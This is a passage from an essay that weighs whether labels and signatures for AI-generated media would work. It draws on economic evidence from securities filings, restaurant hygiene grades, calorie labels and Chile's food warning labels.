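The remaining objection is that one industry group decides whose signatures count. C2PA has more than 300 members and an 11-member steering committee, and every checker that follows the standard must include its trust list. C2PA says it created its own list instead of reusing an existing one, such as the web's, because deciding who made a picture is a different problem from securing a website.

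The standard also lets checkers add lists from other organizations, and IPTC already keeps one of verified news publishers. Checkers should let users add issuers, and may also let them keep an "address book" of individual signers they trust. C2PA therefore has no formal monopoly, but the default list will probably matter most. A small newspaper outside the programme could publish its certificate and ask readers to add it, but few are likely to change a setting to check a picture.

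## Why would anyone disclose bad news, and what do securities filings show?

Labels and signatures don't help readers if the person posting the content would rather not disclose how it was made. Economists have long studied a similar problem with sellers, who usually know more about their goods than buyers do. Under some conditions, even sellers with fairly poor goods will reveal the truth when no law requires it. Economists call this unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an influential version of the argument in 1981.

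### Four sellers

Suppose four sellers have goods of quality 10, 8, 6 and 4. Each seller can prove quality for free, and buyers will pay $1 per point of quality. Buyers can't judge the goods by looking at them, so if no seller discloses, buyers pay the average, $7, for each.

The seller with quality 10 loses $3 this way, so it proves its quality and charges $10. Buyers now know that the three silent sellers have an average quality of 6, and they lower their price. That gives the seller with quality 8 an even stronger reason to disclose, and the price of silence falls again:

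| Sellers still silent | What buyers pay for silence | Who discloses next |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 6, 4 | $7 | 10 |
| 8, 6, 4 | $6 | 8 |
| 6, 4 | $5 | 6 |
| 4 | $4 | Nobody needs to |

In the end, buyers know that a silent seller is selling something worth $4. The worst seller gets $4 whether or not it discloses, so it never has to disclose.

This result depends on sellers being able to prove their quality. If they could only make claims, the seller with quality 4 would claim 10, because the claim costs nothing. Buyers would learn to ignore all claims and go back to paying $7. Economists call such claims cheap talk.

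The proof also has to be cheap. If it costs $1.50, the seller with quality 10 keeps $8.50 after disclosing and the seller with quality 8 keeps $6.50, so both still gain. But the seller with quality 6 would keep only $4.50, which is less than the $5 that buyers pay sellers who don't disclose. That seller stays silent, and buyers can't tell it from the worst seller.

Sellers must also know the quality of their own goods. Suppose a fifth seller doesn't, and buyers value its goods at $7, the average of the other four. If only this seller and the worst one stay silent, buyers will pay either of them $5.50. The worst seller gains $1.50 because buyers can't tell it from the uninformed one.

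Finally, buyers have to be suspicious of sellers who say nothing. If buyers keep paying them $7, the sellers with quality 6 and 4 will both do better by keeping quiet.

### Are people suspicious enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that last condition in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. The sender earned more for a higher guess, and the receiver for a more accurate one. If unraveling worked perfectly, senders would hide only the lowest number, and receivers would guess that number whenever they were shown nothing.

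Senders did show the high numbers, but they hid more of the low ones than the theory predicts. Hiding them worked because many receivers were not suspicious enough when they saw nothing. How much senders hid depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and Jin and colleagues found those expectations accurate on average.

The receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. This matters for AI content because people scrolling through a feed rarely learn which unlabelled pictures were AI-made. Many people who saw the fake of Merz and Epstein, for example, probably never saw the fact-check.

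Unraveling is often incomplete outside the laboratory as well, and why this happens is one of the main questions in Dranove and Jin's (2010) survey, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. For example, before 1934, when US federal law first required listed companies to publish regular accounts, 38% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange did not disclose their sales, and 54% did not disclose their cost of goods. Sommer (1973), in *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market*, used these figures to argue that voluntary disclosure had been inadequate. The same figures also show that most companies disclosed their sales before the law required it, so market pressure led some companies to disclose.

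### Real photographs and AI-made ones

News photographers benefit from proof that a picture came from a camera. Suppose four photographers offer an editor pictures of the same flood, and one has a camera that signs its files. The editor has a reason to prefer the signed picture, which gives the other three a reason to buy such cameras. As more photographers do, unsigned pictures look more suspicious. Signed provenance could therefore spread without a law, at least where buyers care about authenticity and check for signatures.

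Signing probably won't spread to everyone. A photographer with an old camera has to buy a new one, and a photographer at a protest may have a good reason to avoid being traced. Many people also post pictures whose history they don't know, like the seller who doesn't know the quality of its own goods. As long as honest people post unsigned pictures, fakes can go unnoticed among them.

AI use is often bad news, because readers tend to trust content less when it is labeled as AI-generated. Unraveling doesn't imply that someone passing off a fake will confess, just as it doesn't require the seller with quality 4 to disclose. Readers could in principle identify the fake from its missing proof, but only if nearly every real photograph had proof. Until then, getting people to admit AI use will often take a mandate.

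Signing an admission of AI use does little to change this, because readers seldom doubt the admission. A plain label is usually enough, and the main problem is that people leave it off. But readers have little reason to believe an unsigned claim of "No AI used" unless something else deters lying.

AI use can also be good news for the company that discloses it. A company advertising its image generator wants everyone to know that AI made the pictures, so it will label them without being asked.

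### What backs up a company's word

Securities filings show how a law can deter lying without cryptography. A company listed on a US stock exchange writes its own annual report, the 10-K, and files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The report is essentially a long self-declared label, and investors can't check a profit figure in it the way software checks a hash.

In the 1930s, Congress chose to require companies to disclose the facts rather than have the government judge whether each investment was worth buying. Sommer described the choice in these terms while defending the system as an SEC commissioner. Several things make those disclosures more credible than unsupported claims.

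One reason to disclose bad news is liability. SEC Rule 10b-5, quoted in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), prohibits "any untrue statement of a material fact" and the omission of a material fact if leaving it out makes the company's other statements misleading. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Applied to pictures, a rule like this would cover a false "no AI used" label. It might also cover a caption that gave the date and place of a photograph but didn't disclose that the crowd was AI-made. It would not obviously cover a picture posted without words. Securities law addresses this kind of silence with separate rules that list what companies must file.

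Liability also gives other people a reason to check. When the railway company Penn Central wanted to sell bonds, a lawyer for the banks handling the sale insisted on full disclosure, and the sale was cancelled. Penn Central later collapsed, and Sommer believed the lawyer had probably saved investors from putting millions more into it.

Audits also support disclosure. According to *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* (Binz and Graham, 2022), the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 was the first federal law to require audited accounts. An auditor can compare a sales figure with invoices and bank records. Someone auditing an AI label would need similar evidence, such as drafts, original camera files or the generator's logs, and a small publisher may have kept none of it.

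Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer have also had to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. Their signatures identify two people whom the authorities can punish if the numbers are false, although signing doesn't prove that the numbers are right. By contrast, a C2PA certificate usually names only a company or its software.

### Did compulsory disclosure help investors?

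Economists have argued about this for more than 60 years. Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, compared what happened to buyers of newly issued shares before and after the SEC existed. The sample consisted of larger industrial share issues from 1923–28 and 1949–55. Stigler measured each share's price against the whole market for five years, so a score of 100 means that it kept pace with the market:

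| Years after issue | Issued 1923–28 | Issued 1949–55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 |

New shares did badly in both periods, and the first-year results were almost identical. The later group did significantly better only in the third and fourth years. Stigler attributed most of that gap to shares issued in 1928, just before the Great Depression, and concluded that the SEC had done little for investors.

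The results for individual shares fit that conclusion less well, because they varied much less in the later period, with a standard deviation of 23.9 after one year, down from 43.7. In the example of the four sellers, buyers who pay $7 for every silent seller's goods lose nothing on average, because they overpay for the goods worth $6 and $4 and underpay for those worth $10 and $8. Disclosure stops buyers from overpaying for particular goods but doesn't change the average. A successful disclosure law would therefore produce roughly this pattern, a similar average with less variation.

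Stigler's alternative explanation was that the SEC had mainly kept new companies out of the market. Companies less than three years old accounted for 38 of 53 share issues in 1923–27 but only 6 of 26 in 1949–54. Older companies are usually more predictable, so having fewer new ones could by itself have reduced the variation. Stigler's figures can't show which explanation is right.

In 1973 George Benston compared companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had published their sales before the 1934 Act with companies that had not. The Act should have affected the second group more, but Benston found no sign that it had changed their market value. Benston also looked at share prices around the dates when companies filed their reports and concluded that the filings gave investors little new information.

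Sommer replied that nobody expected a 10-K to surprise the market, because investors usually learn a company's earnings weeks before it files. Sommer argued that the filing matters because executives are more careful when they first announce a figure if they know they will soon be liable for it. If that is right, Benston should have looked for the effect on the day earnings were announced rather than the day the 10-K was filed.

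Binz and Graham kept Benston's division of companies but measured share prices at a better time, the three days around each earnings announcement. One measure was how strongly the price reacted to a given amount of good or bad news. After the Act, this reaction grew more at the secretive companies than at the others, which suggests that investors found the announcements more informative. The increase was larger where the SEC enforced the law more actively.

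Investors' reactions grew at once, even though the secretive companies only gradually began to publish their sales. Binz and Graham suggest that other parts of the Act, such as stronger enforcement, mattered more than the sales figures. They had too little data on the Act's costs to say whether its benefits outweighed them.

A second natural test came in 1964, when Congress extended the disclosure rules to most companies whose shares traded "over the counter", outside the exchanges. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen compared these companies with others that the change did not affect and, according to Binz and Graham, found that the newly covered companies had higher share returns and better operating results. Greenstone and colleagues concluded that disclosure makes managers focus more on shareholders' interests. Alternatively, better information may have made investors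 willing to finance the companies more cheaply.

Battalio, Hatch and Loughran (2011), in *Who benefited from the disclosure mandates of the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments?*, dispute the result. Before the amendments, an over-the-counter company became subject to the disclosure rules when it moved to the New York Stock Exchange. After the amendments, such a company was usually subject to them already. If investors valued the rules, the announcement of a move should have raised share prices more before the law than after it, but the researchers found no statistical difference. This is not decisive, because companies preparing to join the exchange may already have been unusually open. It is harder to dismiss their finding that most of the companies in the earlier studies had been giving investors financial information before the law required it.

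The studies don't settle whether the mandates made investors richer. There is stronger evidence that the 1934 Act made companies' numbers more informative, which suggests that a mandate can be useful even when many companies already disclose. Investors have more reason to trust the same profit figure if the company could be punished for inventing it.

A mandate can also make disclosures easier to compare. When the SEC proposed in 1969 that companies report results for each line of business, opponents said that more and more companies were doing so voluntarily. Sommer described a later survey of 70 companies that reported these results in their 10-Ks. Only 45 also included them in their annual reports to shareholders, and only 33 of those presented a breakdown similar to the official one. The competing scales for labelling AI use also make disclosures hard to compare.

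### The same rules with different enforcement

The European Union provides a test of how much enforcement matters. In the 2000s it adopted directives to reduce market abuse and make companies more transparent, and member states put them into national law at different times. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2016), in *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, used these differences in timing to separate the effect of the rules from other changes in the markets. They measured liquidity, which is how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price. Investors trade more readily when they worry less that the other side knows something they don't.

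Liquidity rose after countries adopted the rules, but it rose more in countries that implemented them strictly and had a tradition of stringent regulation. Christensen and colleagues found that countries with weaker regulation did not catch up, and the common rules left countries further apart than before. That divergence is a reason for caution about any AI labelling law that depends on national authorities.

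The SEC's record supports the same conclusion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024) reports that research with better data has found that enforcement makes markets healthier. This addresses the concern that countries with healthy markets might simply be able to afford more enforcement.

### Fraud that nobody catches

Even well-enforced rules miss a lot of fraud. Fraud is hard to count because researchers see only the cases that someone has uncovered. Dyck and colleagues got around this by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and about a fifth of large US public companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and short-sellers (investors who bet on a share price falling) began to examine them much more closely.

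Suppose the extra scrutiny exposed older frauds at 9 in every 100 former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed them at 3 in every 100 other companies. If the two groups had been equally honest beforehand, ordinary scrutiny was catching at most a third of the frauds, since the new auditors could have missed some too.

The real estimate is also about a third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. From this, Dyck and colleagues calculate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Excluding clerical errors, 41% misreport their accounts.

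These figures rest on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, the method would exaggerate how much fraud goes undetected. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier studies that found no difference between Andersen's audits and other firms'. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since the companies settled before any court could decide whether they had meant to deceive.

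Two-thirds of frauds go undetected, even though many people look for them. People outside the SEC do much of this work. The SEC issued an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year between 2001 and 2014, while investors brought 220 class actions. Lawyers watch for sudden drops in share prices and then search the company's reports for false statements, because a successful claim against a large company can pay very well.

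AI labels have few of these advantages. When a caption turns out to be false, no share price falls, and readers who believed it have usually lost nothing they could sue for. The publisher may be an anonymous account with no money. So a label law that relied on liability alone would probably catch a smaller fraction of violations than securities law does, except among large companies that keep records and have a reputation to lose.

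### Changes that investors overlook

Investors can also miss information that a company has disclosed honestly. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared the wording of US companies' quarterly and annual reports with that of their earlier reports. Companies often reuse most of the text, so a substantial change may mean something has happened. They then tested a hypothetical strategy of buying shares in companies whose reports had barely changed and betting against those whose reports had changed a lot.

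The strategy earned up to 1.88% a month more than its risk would explain, or over 22% a year. Changes in the annual reports predicted lower profits and bankruptcies. Yet share prices hardly moved when the companies published the reports, because too few investors compared the new report with the old one. According to Cohen and colleagues, the returns came only later, when the same information appeared in news stories or earnings announcements.

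Length is probably part of the reason. The typical 10-K was more than six times as long in 2014 as in 1995, according to NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*. A changed paragraph deep in a long report is easy to miss. Binz and Graham's finding that investors reacted strongly to earnings is compatible with this, because earnings are a single number that everyone is waiting for, which makes them much harder to miss.

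Sommer conceded in 1973 that most individual investors rarely looked at company filings. They could still benefit if professional analysts read the filings and traded on them, since the share price would then reflect what the analysts found. Platforms and fact-checkers could do something similar for signed records by reading the manifest and showing users a short notice. But platforms may have less incentive to look, because an analyst can profit from spotting an overlooked warning, while a platform may only learn that a popular post needs an unwelcome label.

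## Did hygiene grades and nutrition labels change behaviour?

Few individual investors read a 10-K, but almost anyone can understand a hygiene grade, a single letter on a restaurant's door that customers see just before deciding whether to go in. Hygiene grades and food labels are therefore a test of whether a short disclosure, placed where people make the decision, works better than a long one they have to look for.

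In their influential book *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that disclosure works only when the information becomes "embedded" in the decisions of both the public and the firms. Customers must care about the information, understand it and have it in front of them when they choose. Firms must then notice that customers are choosing differently and find it worthwhile to improve. Restaurant grades were their motivating example and one of two disclosure regimes they found "highly effective", according to *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012).

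Food disclosures vary in who vouches for them and in which side responded:

| Disclosure | Who makes the statement | Who checks it | Where people see it | Who changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene grade | A government inspector | The inspector's own agency | The restaurant's door or window | Diners and restaurants in Los Angeles |
| Calories on menus | The restaurant chain | Health inspectors, mostly for whether a figure is there | The menu | Customers, slightly |
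| Nutrition panel | The manufacturer | A government laboratory, occasionally | The back or side of the packet | Manufacturers, for some ingredients |
| Chile's warning label | The manufacturer, under legal limits | Health authorities | The front of the packet | Shoppers and manufacturers |

### The Los Angeles cards

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted for grade cards, and inspectors began issuing them on 16 January 1998. Inspectors start from 100 and deduct points for each violation, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for evidence of cockroaches. The card shows an A for 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or the score itself if it is below 70.

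Every restaurant got a grade card after its next inspection, but each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to make display compulsory. Until a city did so, its restaurants could choose not to display a bad grade. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used these differences between cities to study 13,544 restaurants, combining inspection records with confidential sales-tax data.

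The average hygiene score rose from about 75 to 90 during the study, but the cards explain less than a third of the increase. In July 1997 the county dropped a subjective part of the inspection, which raised scores by about 8 points, and another change in March 1998 added about 2. After allowing for both changes, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory display raised scores by 4.4 points and voluntary display by 3.3.

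Customers responded too. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score changed. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

Where display was voluntary, revenue rose by 3.3% at restaurants with an A, and those with a B or C did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that news reports had misled customers by emphasizing that the cards were compulsory. Someone who saw no card probably assumed that the inspector had not come yet, so a restaurant could safely hide a B. Readers who hear that a law requires AI labels could make the same mistake and conclude that an unlabelled picture is real.

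Restaurants had been free to post their inspection results in the window for years, and Jin and Leslie were struck that they started only when the county gave them a standard card. This lends some support to a common format for publishers' AI labels. However, restaurants may have displayed the cards because they expected display to become compulsory. The cards also showed an official result, whereas the AI-Disclosure header contains only the publisher's own claim.

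### Did fewer people fall ill?

Inspectors may have become more generous once a low score could drive customers away, so higher scores don't prove that kitchens became cleaner. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions and estimated that the cards had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grading, and officials or commentators cited Jin and Leslie's finding in 61% of the debates examined in Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader's *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019).

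In 1998, hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles but rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive disorders, which cleaner kitchens should not affect, rose slightly in Los Angeles. The original argument was that the fall seemed specific to foodborne illness in Los Angeles, and the grade cards were the obvious explanation.

Ho and colleagues reproduced the result and then collected data for a much longer period. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the original study's data began. The main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. Cases then fell across the region, including in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants:

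| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (cards begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

The rest of California was a poor comparison because most of it had not had the outbreak, and so had no similar peak and decline. Ho and colleagues showed this with a placebo test. They ran the original model as if the other southern counties had introduced the cards in 1998, and got an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

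They also found a mistake in the model. It let foodborne illness and other digestive disorders follow separate trends in Los Angeles but made them share a single trend everywhere else. The table shows how admissions changed after 1998, in logarithms, where −0.19 is a fall of about 17%:

| | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Rest of Southern California, as the model fitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
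| Foodborne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Other digestive disorders | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.05 |

The first two columns are almost identical, so the cards seem to have had no effect. But the model compares Los Angeles with the last column, which makes foodborne illness in Los Angeles appear to have fallen much more than elsewhere, and other disorders appear to have risen more. Together, the two errors create an apparent fall of about a quarter in foodborne illness.

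The corrected model still shows a fall of about 18% over the original period when it compares Los Angeles with the rest of California. The effect disappears when Ho and colleagues also account for the outbreak, either by comparing Los Angeles with its neighbours or by including campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, so that salmonella counts for less.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, accept that the fall in Los Angeles is not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the cards may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, for example if restaurant chains cleaned up all their kitchens in the region. But salmonella in Orange County had already fallen by 18% in 1996, well before anyone in Los Angeles had proposed the cards. Ho and colleagues also tested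 for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them.

The outbreak is the better explanation, so the 20% figure should not be used as evidence for grading. The cards may still have had some health benefit, because the estimates that use Southern California as the comparison are so imprecise that a 10% reduction could easily have gone unnoticed.

The findings on scores and revenue still stand, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. There is also some evidence that restaurants made real improvements. Jin and Leslie found that violations involving the building, such as inadequate ventilation or broken lavatories, fell by about 19% after the cards arrived. An inspector can't easily overlook these problems, because the next inspector would notice them.

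### When nearly everyone gets an A

Once Los Angeles introduced the cards, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Some may have cleaned just enough to reach it, but Jin and Leslie thought it more likely that inspectors were ignoring a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

Ho found a more extreme version in San Diego, which has graded restaurants since 1947. In November 2011, 703 food businesses there scored 90 and only two scored 89. Of the 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C. One inspector told a newspaper in 1980 that an 89 was "a judgment call" and usually led to a warning. A restaurant that got a B could pay for another inspection, and nearly a quarter of those that scored below 90 regained an A within a day.

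San Diego's hygiene scores were more useful than its letter grades. Among restaurants with an A, those that had scored 95 or more had an 80% chance of scoring at least 95 at the next routine inspection, compared with 47% for those that had scored lower. Customers who looked only at the grade card missed this difference.

New York had the opposite problem when it introduced grades in 2010. Its restaurants got a variety of grades, but the grades did little to predict how clean a restaurant would be later. New York counts violation points, and a restaurant with fewer than 14 earns an A. A restaurant that scored in the A range at one initial inspection had a 37% chance of scoring in the A range at the next, compared with 27% for a restaurant in the B range and 20% for one in the C range. One falafel shop got 59 points, then 5 on reinspection, which earned it an A. It then got 16 points, followed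 by 9 and another A.

Ho's explanation is that New York's criteria were too complicated for inspectors to apply consistently. Two newspapers could likewise disagree about whether an article is `ai-assisted` or `ai-generated`, and a simple label doesn't help readers if the people applying it can't agree on what it means.

New York's scores also bunched at the threshold between grades. Before grading, inspectors gave scores of 14 slightly more often than 13. Afterwards, they gave 3,923 scores of 13 and 1,416 of 14. Ho cites a newspaper report that several pizzerias and a bagel shop avoided grading by registering as supermarkets or wholesalers, which the city did not grade. Ho found no discernible health benefit from grading, and inspectors were spending more time regrading low-risk restaurants and less on the most dangerous ones.

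Los Angeles County inspectors deduct 2 or 4 points for some restaurant violations, depending on how serious they think the violation is. In 2017, the county tried to make its grades stricter by deducting another 3 points from restaurants with more than one 4-point violation. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, compared inspections where this penalty could change the letter grade with similar ones where it could not. When it could, inspectors were 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction. The inspectors who did this most were apparently stricter than their colleagues in general, so replacing them might have made the grades less accurate.

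These results weaken the assumption that an outside check makes a disclosure reliable. Inspectors are independent of the restaurants, but they know that a B will hurt the business, which can make them lenient. Software that checks a C2PA signature can't be lenient in this way, so the pressure to misreport falls instead on whoever supplies the statements before they are signed.

### Compulsory in Wales, voluntary in England

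The United Kingdom offers a more direct comparison of voluntary and compulsory display. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, local authorities rate food businesses from 0 to 5 under the same scheme. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme Audit of Display and Business Survey* says that businesses in Wales and Northern Ireland must display their rating, while those in England may choose whether to do so. Wales introduced the requirement in November 2013 and Northern Ireland in October 2016.

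English businesses with good ratings are much more likely to display them. Food Safety News' *Only a quarter of firms with low hygiene ratings display scores* (2020) gives these figures:

| Rating | English businesses that display it |
|---|---|
| 5 | Almost three-quarters |
| 4 | 45% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 0 to 2 | A quarter |

Unraveling was incomplete, since even most businesses rated 4 did not display their rating. Customers who took a missing sticker as a sign of very poor hygiene would often have been wrong.

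Compulsory display greatly increased the share of businesses showing their hygiene ratings. The Caterer, a trade magazine, reported display rates of 89% in Wales and 87% in Northern Ireland, compared with 55% in England. IFST's *Display of food hygiene ratings in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* puts the share of businesses in Northern Ireland with a rating visible from outside at 82%, up from 48% in 2016. Part of that rise might have happened anyway, because the Welsh figure rose from 68% to 84% over the same period without a new requirement.

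Even where the law required it, about one food business in ten did not display its hygiene rating. This is a discouraging precedent for AI labels. A food business has a fixed address, the authorities know its true rating, and anyone walking past can see whether the sticker is missing. A regulator looking for unlabelled AI pictures has none of these advantages.

The share of businesses in England that display their hygiene ratings has since risen to almost three-quarters, the highest since monitoring began in 2011, according to Food Safety News' *Upward trend of hygiene rating display continues in England* (2025). The same research found that businesses overstated how often they displayed their ratings. Publishers could easily do the same when surveyed about whether they label AI content.

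It is less clear that compulsory display made Welsh kitchens cleaner. The share of Welsh food businesses with a 5 rose from 44% to 71% in ten years. Scores on the Doors' *Wales celebrates 10 years of compulsory display* quotes a Welsh minister who credits the law, but standards may have risen without the law. In the Food Standards Agency's 2025 survey, 71% of the Welsh businesses had a 5, against an average of 77% across England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Wales may have started from a lower level, so a fair test would compare how much each country improved over the same years.

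Ratings for all three countries are also online, but an English local authority official complained in research for the Food Standards Agency that the public "still don't know to go on a website" to find them. A trial in San Francisco dealt with this by putting hygiene scores on Yelp, a review site where people were already choosing restaurants. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting the scores reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. An alert shown only on the pages of restaurants with poor conditions reduced them by a further 9%, and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert. These results fit Fung, Graham and Weil's account well, and suggest that a platform's label on a post will have more effect than a public page where suspicious readers can upload a picture to check.

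### Figures from the manufacturer

In the United States, the manufacturer works out the calorie figure on a packet of biscuits, either by testing the food or by calculating from a database of ingredients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not approve the figure in advance. If the FDA checks it, it takes one packet from each of 12 cases in a batch and tests them as a single sample. The law allows calories, sugar, fat and sodium to exceed the declared amount by up to 20%, so biscuits labelled as 200 calories may contain 240.

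A nutrition panel is much closer to a self-declared AI label than a hygiene grade is. But a rival company or a suspicious customer can check the panel by sending the food to a laboratory, and the manufacturer knows this. A finished article contains no comparable evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft.

Studies have found that stated calorie counts are roughly right but tend to be too low. *Food Label Accuracy of Common Snack Foods* (Reiner Jumpertz and colleagues, 2013) tested 24 popular American snacks and found a median of 4.3% more calories than the labels declared, well inside the legal tolerance. Restaurants have less control over portions. *Accuracy of Stated Energy Contents of Restaurant Foods* (Lorien Urban and colleagues, 2011) tested 269 items from 42 restaurants. The average was within about 10 calories of the stated figure, but 19% of the items had at least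 100 calories more than stated.

So unverified statements can be fairly honest when checking is possible, even if it is rare.

### What calorie counts did to orders

New York City made large restaurant chains put calories on their menus in 2008. *Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (Bryan Bollinger, Phillip Leslie and Alan Sorensen, 2011) used Starbucks' sales records to compare its New York branches with those in Boston and Philadelphia, which had no such rule at the time. Average calories per transaction in New York fell by 6%, from 247 to 232. Nearly all of the change came from food, where calories fell by 14%, while customers' choice of drinks hardly changed. Posting calories did not reduce Starbucks' overall revenue.

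The law met all of Fung, Graham and Weil's conditions for customers, since the calorie count was simple and appeared next to the price. Customers used it, but the typical reduction was 15 calories.

Later research suggests that this result was not unusual. Natasha Clarke and colleagues reviewed 25 studies for Cochrane, which evaluates medical evidence, in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (2025). They estimated that calorie labels lead people to choose 1.8% fewer calories, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. Most people evidently order what they would have ordered anyway, though an effect this small could still matter across millions of meals a day.

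### Recipes just under the limit

Manufacturers sometimes respond more than their customers do. Siyi Shangguan and colleagues (2019) pooled 60 studies of several kinds of label in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices*. In the few that covered recipes, manufacturers had reduced artificial trans fat by 64% and sodium by 9%. This reformulation benefits even shoppers who never read the label.

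The trans fat figure is large but comes from only three studies. Trans fat was also an unusually easy target, because manufacturers could replace it without most customers noticing and it was getting a lot of bad publicity at the time. Shangguan and colleagues found no significant change in the calories or saturated fat in products, so labelling doesn't guarantee that manufacturers will change their products.

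Chile began requiring a much simpler label in 2016. Packaged food above a legal limit for sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat must have a black octagon on the front with words such as "high in sugar". Shoppers don't have to interpret a number or turn the packet over. For solid food, the first limits included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams, and the government tightened them in 2018 and 2019.

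*Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Nano Barahona, Cristóbal Otero and Sebastián Otero, 2023) found that the octagons reduced sugar and calorie intake from breakfast cereal by 7% to 9%. Shoppers moved from cereals with an octagon to cereals without one, mostly where they had wrongly believed a product to be healthy, as with granola but not chocolate cereal.

Manufacturers also changed their recipes, and many products ended up just below the limits. Suppose one cereal has 24 grams of sugar per 100 grams and another has 40. The first manufacturer can avoid the octagonal warning label by removing 2 grams. The second would have to remove nearly half the sugar, so it may well leave the recipe alone, even though its customers would benefit more from a change.

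The scores just above the A threshold in Los Angeles look similar, but unlike a cereal's reduction to 22 grams of sugar, they may not reflect a real improvement. An inspector can turn an 89 into a 90 without the restaurant being any cleaner.

A threshold for AI labels could produce either result. If a label were required only when AI had written most of an article, some publishers would have their reporters write more of it, and others would have someone change just enough words to avoid the label. Even having reporters write more might not help readers. Chile wanted people to eat less sugar, whereas an AI label is meant to tell people how something was made, and an article just below the threshold would have no label.

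### The case that mandated disclosure fails

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that laws requiring disclosure rarely achieve their goals. Lawmakers like them because they seem cheap and hardly anyone opposes information. But they work only if the law asks for the right facts, firms present them clearly, and people notice, understand and use them. People also encounter far too many disclosures to read them all, so even a short new one competes with the rest for attention.

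Restaurant grades were one of the few exceptions they allowed, and Ho notes that they presented grading as a model for better regulation. By 2014 they had become sceptical of the "sensational" fall in illness, as Ho and colleagues report, and the reanalysis later showed they had good reason to doubt it.

The evidence on customers mostly supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider. Calorie counts are about as simple as a disclosure can be, and they change a meal by 11 calories. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is weaker for firms. A cereal company can profit from a new recipe if enough shoppers read the octagon, even if others don't, and most of the people who then eat less sugar may never have thought about the label.

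This second effect will probably be weaker for AI labels. A manufacturer can remove what the label warns about and still sell the same cereal, but someone passing off a fake photograph as real has no similar change to make. The labels could still affect legitimate publishers. A newspaper might, for example, pay an illustrator to avoid having "AI-generated" under its pictures.

The competition for attention is also a serious problem for AI labels, because AI is now used in much ordinary work. If using AI to fix grammar or remove a lamp-post requires a label, most posts in a feed could end up with one, and it would be about as informative as an A grade in San Diego. The Yelp alert and Chile's octagon were more useful because many of the alternatives didn't have one. A label reserved for realistic scenes that never happened would share this advantage, though somebody would have to decide which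 pictures qualify.

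## What happened to earlier trust signals on the internet?

Websites were sending disclosures to software long before anyone proposed labels for AI. P3P, an early format, put a self-declared statement in an HTTP header, as AI-Disclosure does, and American phone companies now sign calls much as C2PA software signs pictures. Most of these signals, with the main exception of web encryption, disappointed because someone gained from sending false ones or because few people noticed them.

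### Privacy policies for browsers

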